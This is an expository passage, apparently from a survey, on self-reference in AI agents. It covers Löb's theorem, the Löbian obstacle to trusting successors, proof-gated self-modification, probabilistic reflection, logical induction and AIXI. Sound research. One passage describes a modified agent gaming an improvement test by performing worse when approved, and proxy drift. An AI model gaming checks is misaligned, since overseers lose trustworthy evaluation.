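Kleene's recursion theorem supplies a number for which the statement is true. By the theorem, for any computable function f that turns one program into another, some program n prints exactly the same output as f(n). Alexander chooses this n and lets the machine know whatever follows from its axioms. All the axioms are then true, so everything that follows from them is true, and the machine satisfies factivity. But adding factivity to the axioms would bring back Reinhardt's contradiction.

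Alexander extended this to many machines in his dissertation. If the machines are ranked and the ranking does not descend forever, each can know the exact code of every machine, including its own, and that every machine ranked below it is truthful. If the ranking does descend forever, no machines can know all of this and also some elementary facts about computable ordinals.

### Approving a successor

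Trust between machines matters most when one is about to build another. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty, now known as the Löbian obstacle, for agents that act only on proofs.

Suppose the water-tank program opens a valve only when it has proved, in a proof system S, that the tank will not overflow. It considers replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule. It cannot work out every future action of the new version, so it needs a general argument:

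1. The successor will open the valve only after proving in S that the tank will not overflow.
2. Whatever S proves is true.
3. So whenever the successor opens the valve, the tank will not overflow.

Step 2 is the claim that S is sound. By Löb's theorem, a consistent S can prove "if S proves p, then p" only when it can already prove p. The program therefore cannot complete the argument, even though its successor would reason exactly as it does.

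*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) explains that the same thing happens without any replacement. In one case, an assistant reports that it has proved, in S, the sentence a machine needs before it may act. The machine knows that the assistant uses S correctly and knows what checking the proof will show, but it must still check every line. In another case, the machine has a short proof that a proof of the sentence exists, but the proof of the sentence itself is too long for the machine ever to write out.

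Dropping positive introspection, as Ahrenbach does for belief, would not help these agents, because they act on provability in arithmetic, which satisfies Löb's three conditions regardless of the designer's choices.

### How trust runs out

A program can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic, and let T1 be T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 adds the same assumption about T1, and T3 adds it about T2.

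| Generation | Proof system | Strongest successor in this series it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| First | T3 | T2 |
| Second | T2 | T1 |
| Third | T1 | T0 |
| Fourth | T0 | none |

The fourth program could approve only a successor that uses a system weaker than Peano arithmetic. If arithmetic is sound, so are all four systems, and no generation makes a mistake. But each generation can prove less than its parent. For instance, T1 can prove that T0 is consistent, but T0 cannot, so the fourth program must refuse any action whose safety depends on T0's consistency.

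Starting with T1000 only postpones the end. A first program could instead assume that every system in the series is sound, which would let it approve a successor with Tn for any n. But it has to choose a specific n, and the numbers descend from there. Alexander's ranked machines had the same restriction.

Agents that all use the same system can sometimes trust one another anyway. The post *a simple model of the loebstacle* gives an example with an infinite line of agents that reason in Peano arithmetic. Each can quit for 0 points, explode for −10, or continue. An agent that continues gets a bonus plus whatever the next agent gets. The bonus is 1 for the first agent and halves with each agent after that, so if they all continue, the first agent's total is 2.

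Each agent goes through a list of actions paired with minimum payoffs and takes the first action whose minimum it can prove. Suppose the second agent begins by checking whether exploding is worth more than −10. This check fails unless arithmetic is inconsistent and proves everything. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the first agent cannot rule out an explosion. The most it can guarantee from continuing is 1 − 10 = −9. If its list includes any payoff above −9 and up to 0, it proves that quitting guarantees that payoff, so it quits.

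Suppose every agent begins by checking whether continuing is worth some amount just below the total it could get. If arithmetic proved that they all continue, each check would succeed and they would all continue. Löb's theorem turns this conditional into a proof that they do. The agents trust arithmetic equally in both cases, and only the order of their lists differs, so according to the post this is not a robust basis for trust.

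A rule for trusting successors can also be too permissive. Suppose the tank's pump needs cleaning at some point, and the program is allowed to leave the job to its successor whenever it trusts that successor to get it done eventually. Each generation can then leave the job to the next, so the pump may never get cleaned.

### Reasoning about a smarter successor

The program needs a general argument because, according to Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, it cannot work out in detail what a smarter successor will do. An agent that could do so would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, and they call reasoning that respects it Vingean reflection. *New report* (2015), a page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises their technical report.

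The usual example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but according to *Vingean reflection*, they knew how it searched through possible games and had good reason to believe it was trying to win. Likewise, in the formal theory, an agent may make claims about all of its successor's actions, such as "whenever it opens the valve, the tank will not overflow", but may not rely on a list of them.

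Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, study the problem in formal logic because an agent about to build something smarter than itself would need very high reliability, and engineers already use formal methods where they need that, as in autopilot software. Both they and the later report accept that real agents are unlikely to rely on proofs alone.

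This leaves open how much of the obstacle is an artefact of the model. Soares and Fallenstein reply that many of the same difficulties carried over to early logics that use probabilities. But Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. A set of properties "tiles", as *seeking collaborators* defines the term, if agents with those properties will never modify themselves in a way that changes them. *Understanding Trust* sketches some first tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

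### Acting on what is provable

A designer can handle the simplest cases by changing the rule for action so that if the sentence A permits the machine to act, "S proves A" does too. The machine can then act on its assistant's report. But Weaver gives two cases where this is not enough.

In the first, the machine needs to prove "A(n) is true for every n" but has proved only "for every n, S proves A(n)". No consistent system that includes Peano arithmetic can always infer the first statement from the second. Let A(n) say that n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in S. S can show that it proves A(n) for every n. If n does not code such a proof, a finite check proves A(n), and if n does, S is inconsistent and proves everything. If S could then infer "A(n) is true for every n", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent system.

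In the second case, the machine has proved "either A is true or S proves A". Either half would allow it to act, but it cannot determine which is true.

Weaver's remedy is a new predicate, "is assertible", which means that a perfect justification for the sentence exists. If A holds, then A is assertible, but the system has no rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It also does not assume that every sentence containing the new predicate is either true or false. Under these restrictions, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and in both problem cases it can conclude that the required sentence is assertible.

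Weaver proves that if the arithmetic the machine starts from is sound, the machine will never conclude that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. A designer can therefore safely let the machine act on assertible sentences of arithmetic. The machine cannot show that this is safe, because it cannot derive A from "A is assertible". That argument depends on the designer's belief that the original arithmetic is sound.

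### Proofs of limited length

Real programs can search only for proofs up to a certain length, so one might hope that Löb's theorem does not apply to them. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves that a version of it does. Write □ₖp for "S has a proof of p with at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In simplified form, the theorem is:

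If S proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then S proves p(k) for every k above some limit.

Let p(k) be "the tank will not overflow the kth time the valve opens". If the program could prove in general that a k-character proof of p(k) guarantees p(k), it could prove that all openings after a certain point are safe, without any information about the tank.

For a fixed sentence and a fixed limit on proof length, S can establish the guarantee by checking every possible proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and a limit of 100 characters, that means checking about 10¹⁷⁰ texts. A program that could do this would not need to trust its proofs in advance.

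Critch uses the theorem to show that programs can cooperate. Two programs that can read each other's code play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself when k is large. If there is a short enough proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, and this is the assumption the bounded theorem needs to show that both programs cooperate. One expects both searches to fail, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Critch reports that he saw dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try the question without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first. The two programs need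 not have identical code, whereas an earlier design cooperated only with exact copies and would defect if someone added a comment to one of them.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces an assumption behind the theorem with a proven bound. Critch had assumed that checking a proof inside the system takes a second proof whose length grows only in proportion to the length of the first. The paper proves a weaker, polynomial bound and shows that it is enough for the theorem to hold.

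FairBot's success does not carry over to the water tank, because a proof that the tank will not overflow has no effect on the water. FairBot's proof brings about what it proves, since finding it makes FairBot cooperate.

### Trust held outside the logic

The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an artificial agent can rely on its own reasoning without having proved it sound, as people do every day. Soundness depends on how the agent's symbols relate to the world, so the rules for manipulating those symbols cannot settle it. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling may reason flawlessly from the rules it has and still reach wrong conclusions about a real game. On this view, the agent should believe that its logic L is sound, but hold that belief outside L. It will then expect the conclusion of any proof in L to be true, whoever produced the proof.

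A critic in the comments objects that this only moves the problem. An agent that uses L and also believes L is sound is in effect using a stronger system, L′. The agent can trust agents that use L, but not agents that also believe L is sound, so it cannot trust itself. The critic also asks what the agent would do differently, since the post describes no new design.

The post's author replies that the successor does not need the extra belief. If its task is to produce proofs in L, its creator can trust those proofs whatever else the successor believes. This works for an assistant that only proves things, but a successor that must approve its own successor needs the belief as well. The proposal therefore adds one row to the table of generations above.

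The post's other suggestion seems more useful. The agent treats its own soundness as an uncertain hypothesis, tests it against experience and revises it when the agent's conclusions turn out false. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) takes a similar approach to mathematics. It considers a procedure that estimates quantities from informal arguments and can revise an estimate when given a new argument. Such a procedure might count the mere existence of an argument as evidence, which is a form of trust in itself, and Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out. The paper presents this as plausible but does not prove that it works.

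### Modifications that carry their own proofs

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that a self-modifying system should accept a change only if it comes with a proof. A proposer, which may be a person, a language model or a search program, submits the change with the evidence for it. A small program called the gate checks the evidence and admits or refuses the change, so nobody has to trust the proposer.

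Amin's main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Users can change its rule for applying a function. One proposed change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) becomes 2 × 3 × 4, or 24. The gate accepts this change because it comes with a proof, checked in the proof language Lean, that it only extends what the interpreter did before. For example, (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects another change, which would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

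The gate avoids the Löbian obstacle because it checks each proof as it arrives, so it never needs the general claim that all future proofs will be true. Weaver's machine had to check its assistant's proof in the same way, which is practical when finding a proof takes much more work than checking one. The system gains only the property the gate checks. A gate that admits only extensions would also refuse a repair that corrected a wrong result, since the repair changes the interpreter's existing behavior.

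The gate itself can change, but only if a second gate one level up approves. The second gate could approve a faster replacement if it came with a proof that it accepts nothing the old gate would refuse. That proof would not show that the proofs both gates accept have true conclusions, so someone must still trust the underlying proof checker. One of the open questions Amin lists is which combinations of system and gate cannot work.

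An older design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, has a more ambitious test. The machine may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the change raises its expected utility. If the rewrite replaces its proof searcher, the machine must also prove that the new searcher's future rewrites will be improvements, which runs into the Löbian obstacle again.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that there is also no universal test for whether a modification is an improvement. The argument resembles the one against Reinhardt's machine. A modified agent could run the test on its own code, then perform worse if the test approved it and better if the test rejected it. A test that requires proof of improvement can avoid approving bad changes, but it will also reject some good ones. The paper also describes how an agent's real performance can fall because the proxy measure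 differs from the true objective, even when the agent's goals never change.

Proofs of improvement are hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate. The system tests each proposed change and accepts it only if the evidence is strong enough to keep the total risk across the whole series of changes within a set limit. Some harmful changes may still be accepted. A stricter limit reduces their number, but it also rejects more real improvements or requires more testing.

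## Assigning probabilities to one's own probabilities

A system that is uncertain about its own soundness has to assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs, and self-reference causes problems here too. For example, the sentence "you assign this sentence a probability below 30%" is true if the system gives it 29% and false if the system gives it 31%. But probabilities, unlike all-or-nothing beliefs, allow an answer in between, provided the system does not know its own probabilities exactly.

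### Why exact self-knowledge fails

Let P(φ) be the probability the system gives to a sentence φ, and let w be the 30% sentence, which is equivalent to P(w) < 0.3. Suppose the system always knows its own probabilities exactly, so whenever P(φ) = x, it is certain that P(φ) = x.

- If P(w) is below 0.3, the system is certain that it is below 0.3. It is then certain of w, so P(w) = 1.
- If P(w) is 0.3 or more, the system is certain of that too. It is then certain that w is false, so P(w) = 0.

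Each case contradicts itself, so no value of P(w) is possible.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász released a draft paper with a way round this, which grew out of an earlier workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They started from Alfred Tarski's theorem that no expressive language can contain a predicate for the truth of its own sentences. One standard response is to discuss truth only in a richer language, and another is to leave some sentences neither true nor false. As an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* explains, the second response leaves many ordinary self-referential statements undefined, not just paradoxes, and the language has no predicate for identifying them. Christiano and his co-authors give every sentence a probability instead, and require only that the system know its probabilities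 to within any chosen error:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

This probabilistic reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b. The P inside the outer brackets is the system's own symbol for its probabilities, and the other two stand for the probabilities it actually has. If the system gives φ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.69999 and 0.70001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7. A comment on Yudkowsky's post about the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, compares this to programming, where one never relies on two computed decimals being exactly equal.

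The principle still rules out any P(w) above or below 0.3, by the argument already given, but it allows 0.3 itself because the system then knows only that its probability is extremely close to 0.3. According to the post, the system assigns a probability of about 30% to its probability being slightly under 0.3 and 70% to its being slightly over. The first figure has to be 30% because w is the statement "my probability is under 0.3". An observer who could see the exact value would know that w is false, since 0.3 is not below 0.3.

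### Why a suitable assignment exists

The 30% sentence is a small example of how the existence proof works. We choose a value for P(w), work out what the principle then makes the system certain of, and check which probabilities for w are compatible with that.

| Chosen value of P(w) | What the system is certain of | Probabilities it can then give to w |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | P(w) is below 0.3 | only 1 |
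| Exactly 0.3 | P(w) is within any chosen error of 0.3 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 0.3 | P(w) is above 0.3 | only 0 |

Only a choice of 0.3 is compatible with itself. If the system knew its own probabilities exactly, the middle row would also allow only 0, so no choice would work.

The full proof treats all sentences at once.

1. Call an assignment of probabilities coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and gives probability 1 to every theorem of the theory the system starts from. A weighted average of two coherent assignments is coherent, and so is the limit of a sequence of them.
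2. For each coherent assignment P, list all the true statements of the form a < P(φ) < b. Let F(P) be the set of coherent assignments that are certain of everything on this list. F(P) is never empty, because all the statements on the list are true together when the symbol P stands for the assignment P itself. It also contains every weighted average of its members.
3. Suppose that a sequence of assignments approaches P, and that for each of them we pick a member of its F, such that these members approach Q. Then Q belongs to F(P). If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the assignments approaching P eventually satisfy the same inequality, so the chosen members are certain of it, and so is their limit Q.
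4. By a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, these conditions guarantee that some P belongs to its own F(P). This P is certain of every statement on its own list, as the reflection principle requires.

Step 3 would fail for exact statements about probabilities. Suppose a sequence of assignments gives φ the probabilities 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001 and so on, approaching an assignment that gives φ probability 0.3. Each assignment in the sequence would be certain that φ has a different probability, and none would be certain that it is 0.3.

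### What the reflection principle leaves out

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a suitable assignment exists but gives no procedure for computing it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges this and adds that the result does not yet remove the Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor.

The principle also describes the system from outside. Ideally, the system itself would believe the statement R that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy the principle. But a later result shows that a coherent system that satisfies the principle must give R a probability of 0. A short proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to P(L) = 0.

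1. P(L) is 0. If it were positive, the system would be certain that it was positive, and so certain that L was false, which would make P(L) equal to 0 after all.
2. R implies L. Step 1 relied only on coherence and the reflection principle, so the system can repeat it under the supposition R. The conclusion, P(L) = 0, is equivalent to L.
3. A statement cannot be more probable than something it implies, so P(R) is at most P(L), which is 0.

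The system therefore has a false belief about itself that no evidence can correct. The truthful machine that knew its own code similarly could not know that it was truthful, but it did not have to rule out being truthful.

A nearly identical sentence causes trouble for rational reflection, the idea that one's probabilities should match those one thinks it would be rational to have. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a contradiction from a very weak version of it. Write Cr(A) for the rational probability of A. The weak version is

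Cr(A ∧ Cr(A) = 0) = 0

Christensen's principle implies that it is irrational to give a probability above 0 to "A is true, and the rational probability of A is 0". Elga's amended principle implies the same, at least if the candidates for the rational probabilities can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Now let L be the sentence "the rational probability of L is 0".

1. By the weak principle, "L, and Cr(L) = 0" has a rational probability of 0. Both halves of this statement are equivalent to L, so Cr(L) = 0.
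2. That is what L claims, so we have proved L.
3. A sentence that we have proved should not have a rational probability of 0, so Cr(L) is not 0.

The argument doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false, or reason by supposing something and refuting it, so philosophers who escape the ordinary liar paradox by giving up either of these need another reply. Schechter considers several, such as rejecting even the weak principle, denying that L has a rational probability, or sorting talk of rational probability into levels so that no sentence can refer to its own level. Each has a drawback, and he thinks that rejecting the principle would amount to giving up on finding an acceptable version of rational reflection.

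Step 3 of the argument fails for the system of Christiano and his co-authors. The weak principle is true of the system's probabilities, but the system cannot use it in a proof, because it assigns probability zero to the conjunction of its own coherence and the reflection principle. A defender of rational reflection would find this reply harder to accept because, as Schechter points out, defenders usually treat such principles as something like conceptual truths, which a rational person could surely use in a proof.

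Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead allows some sentences to have no single probability. She adapts a method that Saul Kripke devised for truth, which settles sentences in stages, starting with those that do not depend on claims about truth. For some sentences the method never settles on a number, and the language can express only a range, such as "at least 0 and at most 1". She also restates introspection with a truth predicate. The system is certain that φ has a probability of at least r whenever the sentence "φ has a probability of at least r" is *true*, and this version is consistent. Such a system can give an exact description of itself wherever its probabilities are settled. On a paradoxical sentence, however, it may have only a range to act on, whereas the reflection principle would give a probability of 0.3.

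### A market in sentences

A coherent assignment gives every theorem a probability of 1, so it describes a logically omniscient system. Suppose the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent system must give it the same probability as 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never computed the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable system that can give such facts probabilities below 1.

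Garrabrant and colleagues adapt an old argument for the laws of probability. If someone's probabilities break these laws, a bookmaker can offer her a set of bets that she considers fair but that lose money whatever happens. Applied strictly, the argument requires omniscience, because a bookmaker who has computed a digit of π can make a sure profit from anyone who has not. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only bookmakers with limited computing time.

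On each day n, the system publishes a price Pₙ(φ) for every sentence φ. This price is the system's probability for φ, and a share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A separate program slowly releases theorems. By day n, it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at the published prices. It is efficient if its decision time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its shares have a value in each world that the theorems released so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound.

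For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the proof appears, the trader risks 50 cents a day. After that, it gains 50 cents on each new share, with no further risk. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If "φ or ψ" is a theorem, and shares in φ and ψ cost 20 and 30 cents, then one share of each costs 50 cents in total and the two together are worth at least $1.

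The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call a system that meets this criterion a logical inductor, and they give an algorithm that produces one.

1. It works through a list of all efficient traders, adding another each day. It limits how much each can lose and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. If any efficient trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too.
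2. On day n it searches for prices at which the combined trader's new trades could gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.
3. Over all days, the combined trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. It therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

The prices in step 2 exist because of another fixed-point theorem, Brouwer's, and a rule that a small change in price may cause only a small change in a trader's order. Without this rule, a trader could profit at every price by buying shares in "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" when they sell for less than 50 cents and selling them otherwise. Under the rule, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. The rule has the same effect as the open intervals in the reflection principle, because it keeps traders from reacting to an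 exact price.

### Distant digits of π

Unlike the standard model of knowledge, a logical inductor can represent ignorance that only computing time would remove. Let φₙ be "the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is already far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The system can easily write φₙ down on day n but cannot compute the digit. If no efficient method can pick out digits that are 7 more or less often than one time in ten, then

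Pₙ(φₙ) → 0.1

where the arrow means that the price gets and stays arbitrarily close to 0.1 as n increases. If the price kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could sell shares at that price and pay out an average of 10 cents. Each sentence keeps its price near 10% only until the system learns the digit, and then the price moves to 0 or 1.

If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the theorem's proof appears much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

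A logical inductor is also calibrated, in a sense that needs some care. Take an efficiently listed series of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, each of which the theory can prove or refute. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. Let wᵢ be 1 if the price of φᵢ on day i is between a and b, and 0 if it is not, with a gradual change near the ends of the range. The proportion of true sentences among those priced in this range is then

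(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

If the system keeps assigning sentences probabilities from a to b forever, and the proportion of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to a value from a to b. For example, if the system keeps assigning sentences probabilities of about 80%, about 80% of them will be true in the long run.

The proportion of true sentences may not converge. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each cluster is entirely true or entirely false, depending on whether some distant digit of π is even. A probability of 50% is right for every sentence. But if the cluster of 1,000 turns out to be true, at least 90% of the sentences so far have been true, and a false cluster of 10,000 would then bring that proportion below 10%. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion will come arbitrarily close to the right range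 again and again.

### Knowing its own prices

The theory can describe computations, and the prices are the output of a computation, so some sentences are about the prices themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to price these accurately. For fixed a and b, and any efficiently listed series φₙ, there are margins δₙ and εₙ that shrink to 0 such that:

- if a + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δₙ, then Pₙ(a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b) > 1 − εₙ
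- if Pₙ(φₙ) is below a − δₙ or above b + δₙ, then Pₙ(a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b) < εₙ

The system becomes almost certain, and correct, about whether its probability lies in a given range, except when the probability is close to either end of the range. This gives approximate versions of positive and negative introspection. They are weaker than the principle of Christiano and his co-authors, which requires complete certainty immediately, but an algorithm achieves them.

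Small errors near the ends of the range protect the system from paradox. For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "on day n, my probability for this sentence is below 30%", so that χₙ is equivalent to Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.3. Then

Pₙ(χₙ) → 0.3

If the price were noticeably below 30 cents, traders would know that χₙ was true and buy, and if it were noticeably above, they would sell. The price ends up so close to 30 cents that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it will fall on. Unlike the sentence w, each χₙ refers to a price that someone can eventually compute exactly, so some of these sentences turn out true and others false. The proportion of true ones repeatedly comes close to 30%.

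### Trusting its theory and its later beliefs

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. A logical inductor that learns from it can still come to expect that no one will find a contradiction. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If arithmetic is consistent, then

Pₙ("arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols") → 1

A program that assumed every theory consistent until refuted would also be right about the consistent ones. But given an efficiently generated list of inconsistent theories, the logical inductor comes to assign a probability close to 1 to "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to have appeared by then.

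The system never becomes certain of the general statement that arithmetic is consistent. The probability it assigns to this statement converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the released theorems neither prove nor refute it. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also always become certain of a general claim when it accepts every instance.

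Trust in later beliefs takes two forms. Let m be a day later than n, chosen by a suitable computable rule, and write Eₙ for the average value the system expects on day n. The price today approaches the price the system expects to set later:

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)] → 0

The system will therefore not go on thinking that a series of claims is improbable while expecting to find them probable tomorrow. The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust is, roughly,

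Pₙ(φₙ | Pₘ(φₙ) > p) ≳ p

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to 0". If the system supposes that it will later give φₙ more than 95%, it should now give φₙ at least about 95% under that supposition, even if it currently considers φₙ unlikely.

As it stands, this formula is false for some self-referential sentences. Let φₙ be "on day m, my probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If the system supposes that its later probability will be exactly 50%, it can work out that the sentence is false, so it should not defer to the 50%. The actual theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition with a weight I that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as Pₘ(φₙ) passes p:

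Eₙ[φₙ × I] ≳ p × Eₙ[I]

Here φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, describes this as giving the system only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. If the system supposes only that its later probability for a sentence will be extremely close to 50%, it gives the sentence a probability of roughly 50%.

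This is more self-trust than the Löbian obstacle allows an agent that acts only on proofs. But the theorem covers only later prices in the same market, not a successor that uses a different algorithm. A logical inductor also does not choose actions.

Philosophers also use "reflection" for the principle that a person's probabilities should match her expected later ones. Its defenders argue that anyone who violates it can be led into bets that are certain to lose. Critics reply that this argument assumes people are certain of their own present probabilities. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) argues that the dispute depends on whether people who lack this certainty are nevertheless known to act reliably on their probabilities. A logical inductor approximately satisfies both reflection and introspection without satisfying either exactly, but this does not settle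 the dispute.

### Why none of this helps with a question today

These theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. All the theorems would still hold if its first billion days of prices were replaced with random numbers. They therefore guarantee nothing about any single probability that the system reports today, including its probabilities about itself.

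Nor can anyone calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any margin of error and compute a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1. We could then find out whether any sentence φ was a theorem by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of φ. If φ is a theorem, this search succeeds.
2. For margins of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, look for a day after the computed one on which the price of φ is still outside the margin. If φ is not a theorem, its price settles below 1, so this search succeeds. If φ is a theorem, it never does.

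One of the two searches would always end and give the right answer, but Church and Turing showed that no program can decide this for every sentence, so no program can compute the waiting time.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. Each day it searches by brute force for prices that satisfy a growing number of traders, and it cannot focus on the question someone needs answered. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can carry out but which resembles practical methods that combine the advice of many predictors.

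A logical inductor would be of little use to the water-tank program, which has to decide today whether to open a valve. It is valuable because it proves that a computable system can have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, and trust its later ones, without running into the paradoxes that make exact self-knowledge impossible. It is less clear how much of this is possible for a system that has to answer quickly.

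A decade after logical induction was introduced, *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents it as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies the idea of limited traders to language models without assuming an infinite future. It collects a model's probabilities for a finite set of propositions whose logical relations are known, then measures the largest profit a trader could guarantee by trading at most one share in total. If a model gives 60% to "the 7.40 runs on Sundays" and 55% to "the 7.40 does not run on Sundays", a trader can sell half a share in each for a total of 57.5 cents. Exactly one of the two must be true, so the trader pays out 50 cents and keeps 7.5. The measure also penalises a model that gives different probabilities when someone rephrases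 the question or asks it in another language.

The paper proposes this measure as both a test and a training objective. Unlike the logical induction criterion, it can be applied to a model's answers today. It would detect inconsistencies in a system's reports about its own confidence, but it would not detect every error. For example, suppose a model gives 90% to "the 7.40 runs on Sundays" and 10% to its negation, in every language and wording. A trader could not make a guaranteed profit on that pair, even if the railway withdrew the train two years ago.

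## Predicting a world that contains the predictor

A logical inductor only sets prices, but an agent also acts, and its actions change what it has to predict. Suppose the water-tank program must forecast tomorrow's water level. The level depends on the rain and on how often the program opens the valve, which depends on its forecasts. If a second program controls another valve on the same tank and forecasts the first program's decisions, each program's forecast depends on the other's.

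A learning system can usually expect its predictions to become accurate if it gives a positive probability, however small, to the way the world really works. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. The condition is hard to meet when the world includes the system itself.

### Why AIXI leaves itself out

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that learns about an unknown environment and acts to collect as much reward as possible. It builds on Solomonoff's method of prediction, which averages the forecasts of all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Hypotheses gain weight when they predict the observations well.

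Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,000 and gives every actual observation a probability of 1. The average then gives the actual sequence a probability of at least 1/1,000. It can therefore give the correct next observation a probability of 50% or less at most nine times, because ten such errors would reduce the probability of the sequence to 1/1,024 or less. This limit holds however long the sequence is, but only if the average includes the true hypothesis.

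AIXI is not among its own hypotheses, because no program can predict every computable sequence. For any program that predicts the next binary digit, a second program can run it and output 0 if the predicted chance of a 1 is at least 50%, and 1 otherwise. The first program then never gives the actual digit more than a 50% chance, even though the sequence is computable. AIXI's hypotheses also include some environments whose probabilities a program can only approach from below, without knowing how close it is, but AIXI's own behaviour is outside this larger class too. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that any environment containing another AIXI is also outside the class, and that AIXI may never learn to predict such an environment.

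*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. AIXI likewise assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite how it chooses actions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists this assumption among the theory's shortcomings.

More computing power does not solve the problem. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) considers programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. If the oracle's answers are fixed, none of these programs can compute the best predictor for their class. A stronger oracle makes that predictor computable, but it also creates a larger class of programs, none of which can compute the best predictor for the larger class.

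### Treating actions as more data

The simplest fix is to have the agent predict its own actions the way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Its hypotheses describe the whole sequence of actions and observations, whereas AIXI's describe only how the environment responds to actions.

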